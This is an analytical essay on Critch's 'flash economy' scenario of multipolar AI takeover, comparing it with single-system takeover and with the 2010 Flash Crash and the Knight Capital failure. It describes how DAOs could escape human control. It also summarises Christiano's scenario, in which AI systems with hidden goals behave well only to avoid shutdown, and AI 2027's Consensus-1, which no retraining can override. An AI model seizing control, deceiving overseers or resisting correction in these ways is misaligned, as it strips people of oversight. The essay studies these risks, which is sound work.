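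Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which removes the paper trail that auditors rely on. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or are only keeping them happy. The courts don't stop the companies, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods. The story then ends as v.1d does.

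In v.1a, existing companies change from the inside, and boards, auditors and courts each get a chance to object. In v.1d, new organisations grow up beside the old ones, too fast for those bodies to examine them properly. The faster v.1d also needs leaks, gifts to homeowners, armed drones and factories that copy themselves, none of which appear in v.1a. The slower v.1a requires less technology and less malice, but it also requires people to keep failing to act for years.

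Critch has a practical reason for telling the fast version as well. Machines make more of the decisions in it, so computer scientists can describe more of it in exact technical terms. He suggests that some researchers might first work out how to prevent the fast stories, then see what changes when slower humans carry out some of the steps.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch credits several forerunners. The closest is the "ascended economy", a term coined by the blogger Scott Alexander for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving them. His 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* starts with a single company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Every step makes business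 sense, but eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the company does nothing for anybody.

Alexander reduces this to two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and produces steel. They could keep trading with each other and growing without any human customers. Critch's factories do the same on a larger scale, making materials to trade and to build more factories.

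But Slate Star Codex also gives reasons to doubt that a loop like this would form. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people, so every chain of customers should lead back to a human. The owners at the end of each chain of investment should be human too. Alexander thinks the link to humans could break if a closed loop formed by accident, or if small errors added up along a very long chain. If each of a hundred companies in a row preserved 99% of the previous one's goals, about 37% would be left.

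He mentions a small real example of an accidental loop, in which two pricing programs pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. It was harmless, since nobody had to buy the book. Alexander doesn't expect this to happen to a whole economy. He thinks a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it, which is the one-system scenario.

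The other forerunner is Philip K. Dick's 1955 science-fiction story "Autofac". After a devastating war, a network of automatic factories keeps delivering goods to the survivors, who can't stop it from using up the Earth's resources. When they destroy a delivery, the truck orders an identical one. They finally set neighbouring factories fighting over scarce materials, but then discover an underground factory sending out metal seeds to grow new ones. In Critch's story, the agreement on three sectors prevents people from turning the DAOs against each other in this way, at least until the DAOs come into conflict themselves.

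Critch groups his story with other scenarios, including races between AI companies to lower their safety standards. He notes that such races have sometimes led to better standards instead.

### Where people could have stepped in

The story doesn't identify a point of no return, so the middle column below is inferred from what the DAOs have and haven't done by each stage.

| Time | What people could still do | What stands in the way |
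|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | Refuse GasCoin, or ban the few dozen DAOs | Nothing has gone wrong, and anyone can run the free software again |
| Days 60–150 | Stop selling computing power to DAOs and turn down their deals | Each deal pays, and leaks weaken companies that hold out |
| Around month 6 | Halt work on the defended sites | Few people know how much of the economy DAOs now influence |
| Months 6–12 | Seize the sites or cut off their supplies | Free homes and food are popular, and the news is favourable |
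| Year two | Very little | The factories are armed, and people depend on them |

The easiest time to act is in the first five months, when the DAOs own little they could defend. The last realistic chance probably comes while human construction firms are still building the defended sites, because the sites are large and can't move, and the builders could walk away. That chance comes months before anyone has been hurt, when only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much business goes through DAOs.

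Even they would have trouble persuading anybody. Critch points out that the DAOs appear to be doing good, unlike a pandemic, which governments can see is harmful. An official who wanted to stop the DAOs would have to take free houses away from voters based on a prediction. Some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle, which makes stopping them even harder.

The news sites make the problem worse, and fact-checking wouldn't fix it, because the early leaks are true. The damage comes from the choice of which truths to publish and when. By the second half of the year, almost everyone in the world is seeing articles that DAOs have selected to make the new economy look good.

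In v.1d, Critch says little about rivalry between governments, only that they respond slowly and with poor coordination. Critch gives a reason in v.1c, another slow version of the story. Regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries must follow or lose importance. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

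A ban might fail even if governments agreed on it. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical automated ride-hailing service that takes payment in digital currency and gives a small reward to whoever supplies its computing power. Police could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running unless they also arrested every driver and passenger. DAOs built on free software would be similarly hard to ban while they exist only as code. Mines and factories are easier to find, which is another reason the construction period matters.

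### What the story leaves unexplained

An admiring reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objects that nearly all its scenarios assume an economy so efficient that a large part of it can always make the most profitable change, and always does. In reality, big enough companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt. The reviewer expects that more work on the scenarios could resolve most of these problems.

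The objection is stronger against v.1d than against the slow versions. Between days 90 and 150, almost every major company has to approve deals with software that didn't exist five months earlier. Lawyers have to read the contracts, and sellers have to accept GasCoin or find someone who will exchange it. DAOs can write emails quickly, but people still have to answer them. If all this took two years instead of two months, the ending might be the same, but the flash economy would no longer be a sudden catastrophe.

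It is also unclear who owns the DAOs. Developers create them and presumably expect to profit, but neither the developers nor CoinMart plays any further part in the story. Someone must be able to spend the GasCoin. If the owners are people, at some point they lose control of very valuable property, which the plot never shows.

Someone also has to pay for the free houses. At $50,000 each for land and materials, 100,000 houses a day would cost $5 billion a day, or about $1.8 trillion a year. Other DAOs subsidise the project because it improves their public image, but this is a large sum to spend for that benefit.

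The disarmament deal is harder to believe than the housing. Leaders who distrust one another all have to agree within weeks, and their armed forces have to obey. A few drone visits might frighten a president, but they might just as easily provoke the war the deal is supposed to prevent. Without disarmament, at least one government would still have the means to attack the factories in year two.

The story depends on a very large jump in ability in the first 90 days, before almost everything else in the plot. Software for arranging business deals becomes able to predict markets and institutions extremely reliably. Critch explains the change only by saying that the DAOs bought computing power and experimented.

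## Does the flash economy depend on a fast takeoff?

If Critch's DAOs could become so capable by day 90 only through a sudden jump in AI, the flash economy may be a version of the one-system story rather than a second kind of catastrophe. This objection has five steps.

1. In the flash economy, people lose control of the world's production in little more than a year.
2. This happens so quickly because AI-run companies gain abilities that no human company has, such as predicting institutions reliably and inventing new machines within weeks.
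3. Companies could gain such abilities in months only if AI made a sudden jump, which is a fast takeoff.
4. A jump of that size would also let one system take over, if one developer kept it secret.
5. So the flash economy is not a separate danger. It is the one-system story with the breakthrough shared out.

AI governance researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin came close to this view in 2021 when they compared seven well-known takeover scenarios. They describe the flash economy as a multipolar version of the "brain-in-a-box" scenario, in which a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the multipolar version, several systems become superintelligent over several months. Critch never calls his DAOs superintelligent, but the word is a fair description of software that can outguess the stock market and negotiate away the world's nuclear weapons.

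The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. Two catastrophes can share a cause and still need different remedies. For example, containing one developer's system does nothing if dozens of companies already have copies. The objection is stronger as an argument about how likely the flash economy is. Someone who thinks a sudden jump in AI is unlikely should think the flash economy is unlikely too, and can't cite it as the danger that remains once the sudden jump is ruled out.

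### Taking the jumps out of the plot

The plot contains three leaps in ability, which don't all matter equally: prediction by day 90, new machines by day 120, and factories that copy themselves in the second year.

Without the leap in prediction, the DAOs could still browse the web and arrange deals by email, which is no longer far-fetched. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) mentions a prototype shopping agent that became notorious for overpaying for eggs, and an early DAO would probably be about as skilled. But such DAOs would be ordinary brokers with low costs. They would have no stock-market fortune to spend on property companies and no private information to leak, so companies could refuse to deal with them. They would be unlikely to reach almost every major company by day 150, and nuclear-armed governments would be unlikely to let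 them broker anything.

Suppose instead that the DAOs can still predict well but can't invent machines. They become rich and influential, and they can sway the news, but they have to buy robots from existing manufacturers and wait their turn for them. People still run the mines and power stations, and could stop the flash economy by refusing to work for it.

The self-copying factories are the least important of the three for loss of control. DAOs with good robots could house and feed a billion people without them, and by then nobody could switch the DAOs off without leaving those people hungry. Without the factories, though, the end would not come quickly. Even an automated economy that doubled in size every year, which would be extraordinary by past standards, would take almost seven years to grow a hundredfold, so shortages of farmland and water would build up over years, in public view.

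Without all three leaps, the flash economy is close to Critch's slow version, v.1a, in which ordinary companies automate over several years. So the objection succeeds against the flash economy as a sudden catastrophe but does not refute the slower story.

A sudden jump in a single ability probably wouldn't be enough to produce a flash economy, though it is easier to imagine than a jump in every ability. Martin has sketched a takeover by a system that is only slightly ahead of its rivals overall but exceptionally good at one thing, such as manipulation or cyberattack. The DAOs in a flash economy, however, need forecasting, persuasion, engineering and robotics within a few months of each other, and a jump in all of those is hard to distinguish from a fast takeoff.

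### The same process at a slower speed

Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that such processes can arise however fast the agents in them operate. Their likelihood depends on the structure of the agents' interactions, meaning who competes with whom and under what rules. If careful companies lose customers to careless ones, the result should be the same whether this takes nine months or nine years.

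That answer still allows for a catastrophe caused by many systems, but not a sudden one. In a fast story, speed explains why nobody intervenes. A slow story needs another explanation for why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years as warning signs accumulate. Clarke and Martin point out that it replaces the assumption about speed with assumptions about society.

Martin later worked through these assumptions for all seven scenarios. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, a short summary of both pieces of work, explains that he compared the scenarios by the crucial decisions people make, the strength of competitive pressure, the abilities a system needs to take over, and what he calls "hackability", or how far short-term fixes can keep AI systems behaving well. His assumptions for the three scenarios that matter here are roughly these.

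| | One system, fast | Flash economy | Production web over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that lead to disaster | Building the system, and perhaps releasing it | Building it, then publishing or sharing it | Building it, automating widely, and responding badly to warnings and small disasters |
| Pressure to keep using AI | Hardly matters after release | Strong, because the benefits are large and arrive early | Very strong, for years, even as people visibly lose control |
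| Ability needed to take over | Enough to defeat everyone from almost nothing | Enough to do so after building its own infrastructure | Less, because the systems already run much of the economy |
| Short-term fixes | No time to try them | Might work, but no time to apply them everywhere | Work for a while, then fail |

The flash economy has the speed of the scenario in the left-hand column and the competition of the one in the right-hand column. It makes a milder assumption than either about how hard the faults are to correct. Each DAO's faults might be easy to correct, but hundreds of DAOs are spreading faster than anyone can organise the corrections.

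Martin makes two historical comparisons that support opposite conclusions about how believable the right-hand column is. If governments and companies kept deploying AI through a series of worsening accidents, they would be acting as if the United States and Soviet Union had used nuclear weapons in every war of the 1950s, when in fact both held back. But if everyone gave up a hugely profitable technology at the first good evidence of danger, it would be as if the world had stopped increasing its fossil fuel use in the 1960s, when plausible evidence of climate change first appeared. In fact, fossil fuel use kept growing.

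Which comparison fits depends on how soon the harm follows the profit and on who suffers it. In the production web, harm comes late and falls on everybody, so climate change looks like the better comparison. One difference, according to a critic in the discussion under Critch's story, is that a handful of governments have enough power over companies and smaller countries to force a slowdown if they learn in time that the alternative is their own death. They would be acting from self-interest, much as they have in avoiding nuclear war. The critic sees an exception if AI lets small firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers can block them, which would be another sudden jump.

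Competition itself may also be weaker than the slow story requires. Christiano argued in the same discussion that an economy squeezes out people who spend money on human welfare extremely slowly. Suppose owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one conscientious owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If each fortune grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then when the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the conscientious owner's fortune has grown about 6,900-fold. The owner has lost just under a third of their share of the economy. (Christiano's own rough figure was half.)

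The loss depends on how much the economy grows, not how long the growth takes. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 310 years at 3% a year, but a little over 13 years if the economy doubles every year. So this sort of competition is a danger within anyone's lifetime only if growth is already explosive, which is much of what Critch's reply was meant to avoid assuming.

Critch expects carelessness to bring a far bigger advantage early on. He imagines a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep the company's decisions in line with what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up, though it wishes every other board would slow down too. A company that decides in seconds could plausibly outcompete one that waits for a board meeting. Neither Critch nor Christiano has data on how big the advantage would be, and the plausibility of the slow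 version depends heavily on it.

### Slow dependence, sudden failure

A catastrophe can also be sudden without a sudden jump in AI if people come to depend on AI slowly and the failure comes quickly. The second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes such a case, in which AI systems improve gradually and people give them more and more to do. Some have picked up goals of their own in training, such as not being shut down, and they behave well because misbehaviour would get them switched off.

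A local shock then occurs, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly to conditions that were absent from their training. Their failures make conditions more unusual for the systems around them, which fail in turn. When the cascade ends, people are left with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. The takeover succeeds because society is weak at that moment, so the systems can be much less capable than the superintelligence in Bostrom's book.

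The danger could grow without anyone noticing. Suppose 100 essential services each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. Now suppose that over a decade all 100 come to run on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of a fault that brings down every service using it. Each service is as reliable as before, and the average is still one failure a year, but the chance that all 100 fail together is now 1% a year.

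Someone checking each service separately would see no change. This is an extreme case, since in practice operators use different models and some keep manual controls, but any move towards shared models changes the odds in the same direction.

A cascade doesn't require hidden goals either. Schneier on Security warns that millions or billions of agents, each doing exactly what it should, could collude in ways nobody can predict, like a stock-market flash crash that spreads beyond finance. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin puts cascading failures of interconnected infrastructure among "decay" scenarios, in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without taking over. He has also outlined a series of separate accidents, such as an AI adviser misleading a government into terrible policies or autonomous weapons attacking cities before anyone can destroy the weapons,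 each of which leaves society less able to cope with the next.

This version of the flash economy keeps the many systems and the sudden loss of control, the two features that matter most to the comparison with a takeover by one system. Critch might not recognise it as his story, though, because it has none of the boom's free houses or new factories, and its cause is reliance on systems that fail together rather than competition to produce.

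A cascade is also less likely to be permanent. After a blackout, for example, engineers restart the grid. A cascade would become irreversible if people had forgotten how to run things by hand and ran out of food before they relearned, or if the surviving systems resisted repair. Christiano's version relies on such resistance, so unlike Schneier's, it depends on the systems being misaligned.

Military systems might need neither. Martin describes an automated war in which AI systems loyally serve the countries that own them but are bad at judging one another's strength and their own chances of winning. They go to war because they committed in advance to fight. The objection is that an AI good enough to command an army should be able to forecast such a disaster and warn its owners, who would be unlikely to give it irrevocable control if it couldn't. One reply in the discussion of Critch's story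 is that leaders might trust the AI in war just because it had done well at everything else. I don't think this reply is far-fetched, since governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

### Fast enough to surprise, slow enough to copy

Critch's flash economy requires AI to improve within a certain range of speeds. If it improves too slowly, governments have time to react. If it improves too quickly, whoever is ahead wins before anyone else catches up, and one system takes over. Clarke and Martin describe the required jump as faster than any before it but slow enough for several systems to share the new capabilities.

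The diffusion lag sets the upper limit on this speed. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles at a steady rate, and rivals reach each level four months after the leader. The leader is then always ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

which grows very quickly as the doubling time shrinks.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times |
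| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | About 400 times |

If capability doubles every two weeks, it grows about 8,000-fold in six months. Growth that fast would surprise everybody, but it would be unlikely to leave competitors equal. Rivals would have to copy each advance within two weeks to keep the leader's advantage down to a factor of two.

So the window is narrow if developers keep secrets and much wider if they publish. CoinMart's release of its bargaining software to everyone on day 1 is therefore an important detail of Critch's plot, because it cuts the lag for the original code almost to nothing. Martin likewise says of the story in general that somebody must leak or share the breakthrough quickly or one group will monopolise it. But after the release, many of the DAOs start their own research programmes, and they don't have to publish the results. A DAO that found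 a better method on day 70 could be far ahead of the others by day 90, and Critch doesn't explain why this doesn't happen.

The lag might also shrink as AI speeds everything up. If AI sped up copying and invention by the same proportion, the leader's advantage would stay the same at any speed. Clarke and Martin think the lag would shrink by less than this, because sharing an advance depends partly on people and institutions, which AI can't speed up as much as research. A faster takeoff therefore makes several comparable powers less likely, though how much less is very uncertain.

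### What a lead is worth

An advantage of two or 400 doesn't measure a leader's power, partly because the advantage has to be combined with the leader's resources. Suppose the leader owns 5% of the world's AI chips and its advantage is in useful work per chip. It would do about a tenth of the world's AI work with an advantage of two, and about 95% with an advantage of 400. Even then, other people would still own most of the ports, farms and armies.

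Turning knowledge into power takes time, too. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), uses the example of nuclear fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and having the bomb did not give the United States control of the world. A four-month lead could run out before its holder had built anything with it. Wu adds that rivals need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time than preparing to dominate. That rule is reasonable for armies but may be a poor one for cyberattacks, because a defender has to close every hole and an attacker needs only one.

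The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a slow takeoff can still produce a single winner. In his scenario, many AI systems work throughout the economy and none makes a sudden jump. One buys more computing power and invests more in improving itself, so it pulls steadily ahead. If progress has become a hundred times as fast as today, a one-year lead is like a hundred-year lead, and a country with the technology of 2021 would easily defeat one with the technology of 1921.

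The comparison is strongest if AI research speeds up while the rest of the world doesn't. If everything speeds up together, as when copying keeps pace with invention, a one-year lead becomes a hundred times as hard to get and Kokotajlo's leader gains nothing. There is also no agreement on how big a lead a system would need. Judging by economics, it might need a substantial fraction of the world's resources before it could take on everyone else, but history suggests it might not need to be much more intelligent than a clever person. These estimates are so far apart that calculating the lag can't settle whether the leader could take over.

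### From many systems to one

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, examines whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The answer could change over time, because rivals that begin as equals may find it better to merge than to compete.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-writers published in April 2025, contains such a merger. The United States and China each have a superintelligent system, and they need a treaty that neither can break. The two systems design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. No later order or attempt at retraining can take precedence over that purpose. This creates, without any conquest, a single agency that neither country can overrule on anything the treaty covers, which comes very close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

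The three DAOs in the flash economy strike a weaker bargain, since each still has to spend resources defending itself against the others. If they could build a referee that all three trusted, they could save most of those resources, so a system like Consensus-1 would appeal to them too. Each would worry that the others had hidden something in the referee's design, but DAOs that can invent new machines in a month might well solve that problem.

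If none of the DAOs cared about human survival, whether they merged or stayed apart would make little difference to people. But it matters for the objection, because if a flash economy tends to end in a singleton, "many systems" describes how the catastrophe starts better than how it finishes. The distinction would then be most useful early on, when people could still prevent or break up a deal.

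### How likely is each?

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century through a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their AI and its safety. He estimated at most about a 3% chance that one system would take over the world. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers.

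On these numbers, many-system extinction is at least three times as likely as takeover by one system. But the race to the bottom can take decades, so the 10% covers v.1a and every other slow version as well as fast ones like the flash economy. Critch didn't say how much of the 10% comes from the fast versions.

A survey of leading researchers in AI safety and governance, whose results Clarke and Martin reported the same year, has a similar gap. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among different explanations. The average shares were:

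- 16% for a superintelligent system taking over, roughly as in Bostrom's book;
- 16% for the second part of "What failure looks like", where systems seek influence and then seize control;
- 18% for the first part, where people gradually hand over power to systems with badly chosen goals;
- 26% for war and misuse;
- 25% for everything else.

The two stories from "What failure looks like" involve many systems and no sudden jump. Together they received 34%, about twice the share of the single superintelligence. The flash economy had no category of its own. It could account for some of the last 25%, but several respondents who chose that category described variations on the other stories. Because the question was conditional on a catastrophe, these shares don't measure how likely one is.

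A commenter on Critch's story argues that a slower takeoff lowers both the risk from a single system and the risk from many, but lowers the second by much less. If AI improves slowly enough, a single system has almost no chance of getting far ahead without anyone noticing, but a badly organised society can still hand over control bit by bit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff carries a 10% risk of catastrophe from one system and a 10% risk from many, while a slow takeoff carries risks of 1% and 6%. The risk from many systems is lower in the slow case, but its share of the total rises from half to six-sevenths. Somebody who expects a slow takeoff would then have reason to worry less overall, and mostly about many-system failures.

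The argument applies to slow automation and to cascades among systems that people already rely on, but not to the flash economy. The flash economy scenario depends on the same jump in capability as a takeover by one system, so a slower takeoff should make both less likely to about the same degree.

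## The 2010 Flash Crash and the Knight Capital failure

Financial markets have already failed suddenly while using ordinary software whose abilities had not suddenly improved. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, thousands of traders, many of them using automated programs, sent US share prices sharply down and back up in 36 minutes. The crash arose from the way many programs interacted. On 1 August 2012, by contrast, a faulty program at one firm, Knight Capital, ran up losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight owned that program and could have switched it off.

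### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Schapiro (2010), then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that worries about Greece's finances and the British election had helped push the Dow Jones index down about 1.5% by 2 p.m. on the day of the crash. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the SEC wrote with the futures regulator, the CFTC, reports that the main indices were later down more than 4% and then fell another 5–6% within minutes.

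The fall began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual-fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect its investments against a falling market. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the order took. The joint report and *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, give this sequence, in Eastern time.

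| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts. Some traders buy them and sell shares at the same time, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level early that day. The exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds |
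| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop |

The selling program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

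This produced a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell about 900 in the next. If other programs then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 40,000, it tries to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived. The fund company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts over more than five hours, using a method that took price and time into account.

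The five-second halt was a circuit breaker meant to stop chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software paused trading when such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until the market reopened with an auction.

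Much of the large order was still unsold at that point. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that one firm under scrutiny sold from 2:32 to 2:51. If it was the same firm, it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts at about 7,000 a minute after the halt, up from 2,600 a minute before it. Yet the price was now rising. The shortage of buyers at 2:45 therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the order.

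The halt covered only the E-mini, so individual shares kept falling. Some traded for a cent because the only buy orders left were *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that the exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities.

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from a reference price. According to the Federal Register (2010), their guideline for events of this size was 10%, but they chose the higher figure that day through an unclear process that added to the confusion. For a share with a reference price of $40, they cancelled sales at $16 or less, so someone who had sold at $17 had to accept that price.

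### Who caused the Flash Crash?

The CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, rejected the emphasis on the large order. It said the sale was legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). But daily volume is the wrong comparison, because by 2:45 the program had sold 35,000 contracts into a market where buyers wanted barely 1,000 more.

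FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, questioned about 20 of the most active firms and found no evidence that a mistaken order, such as a mistyped number, had played a part. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit."

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he faced 22 criminal counts, some related to *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to two counts. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but he had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash.

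The best evidence about high-frequency traders comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which handled about a third of the volume on the earlier days. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. As prices fell, investors making lasting sales sold about 34,000 more contracts than those making lasting purchases bought. The high-frequency traders couldn't have absorbed that difference without taking on far more risk than usual.

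The traders bought at first, but shortly before the halt they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as the price dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change during the fall in the second-by-second relationship between the traders' holdings and prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues judged high-frequency traders less harshly over the years. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues still held that the traders had contributed to it. In the published version, they state mainly that the traders' trading pattern did not change.

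The accounts could still have made the crash worse. A program that sells whatever it is holding within seconds causes little trouble when there are plenty of buyers, but it can deepen a crash when there are few. The accounts' normal trading on 5 May therefore gave little indication of what would happen on 6 May, and testing systems one at a time has the same limitation.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

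Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, the firm moved the part of the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg.

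In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that each contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without recording that it had filled them. The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

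Knight could have disconnected the program at any time. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and did not display the firm's limits. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

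The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic cut-off at that limit would have prevented almost all of the loss, and so would having another technician check the servers.

Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC already required brokers to have controls against such orders, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

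Most of Knight's trades stood. After the Flash Crash, regulators had given exchanges less freedom to choose which trades to cancel, and under the new rules the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Outside investors rescued the firm within a week, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

Better checks inside Knight would have prevented its failure. A more cautious selling program might have prevented the Flash Crash, but the market would still have been exposed to the next large order from somebody else. Protecting it from that required rules that applied to everyone.

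### The safeguards and their record

US regulators banned stub quotes after the Flash Crash and introduced or strengthened three other safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Price bands | Trades can't go through too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies, and doubles in the last 25 minutes of trading. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes |
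| Market-wide halts | All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day |
| Pre-trade checks | Brokers must block erroneous orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach an exchange |

The Flash Crash didn't trigger the earlier market-wide rules, because their first threshold was a 10% fall and prices fell a little over 9%. Knight's failure came after the brokers' rule of November 2010, and it shows that a required check is useless if a firm doesn't connect it to the program it is supposed to stop.

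The price bands worked badly on 24 August 2015. After steep falls in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5% at the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. According to SEC staff, the bands paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a share.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves by selling the shares. They held back, and some broad funds briefly lost more than a third of their price, although the shares they owned had fallen far less. The price limits then slowed the recovery. Each pause made sense for the security it applied to, but together the pauses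 let fund prices diverge from the value of the shares the funds owned.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new market-wide circuit breaker. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The two limits were so close together that after the first halt investors had a strong reason to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, including the first halt. The authorities abandoned the breaker that night, after four days of trading.

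In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US circuit breaker stopped all share trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the day's fall never reached the 13% limit. A review by exchanges and trading firms found that the halts had worked as intended. Prices kept falling until 23 March because investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less. Nobody knows how the market would have behaved without the halts, so March 2020 is weaker evidence for halts than the 2010 rebound, which began within seconds.

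### What carries over to AI-run companies

Knight's failure shows why AI-run units may need automatic limits, since its staff were still looking for the fault while the losses mounted. But the markets had several advantages that a flash economy would lack.

Exchanges could cancel trades because a trade was at first only an entry in their records. In 2010, buyers and sellers exchanged money and shares three business days after the trade. Early in Critch's story, the DAOs' deals also exist mainly as records, though a payment in digital currency can be very hard to reverse. Once construction firms have built defended factories, canceling the deals would not remove the factories.

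The E-mini was also easy to halt because all its trades passed through one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges, which is why the five-second pause didn't protect them. The DAOs deal with thousands of companies by email, in many countries, so no operator could pause them all. A pause would also be harder to justify. Stock markets already close every night, but people who rely on AI-run farms and power stations can't do without them for long.

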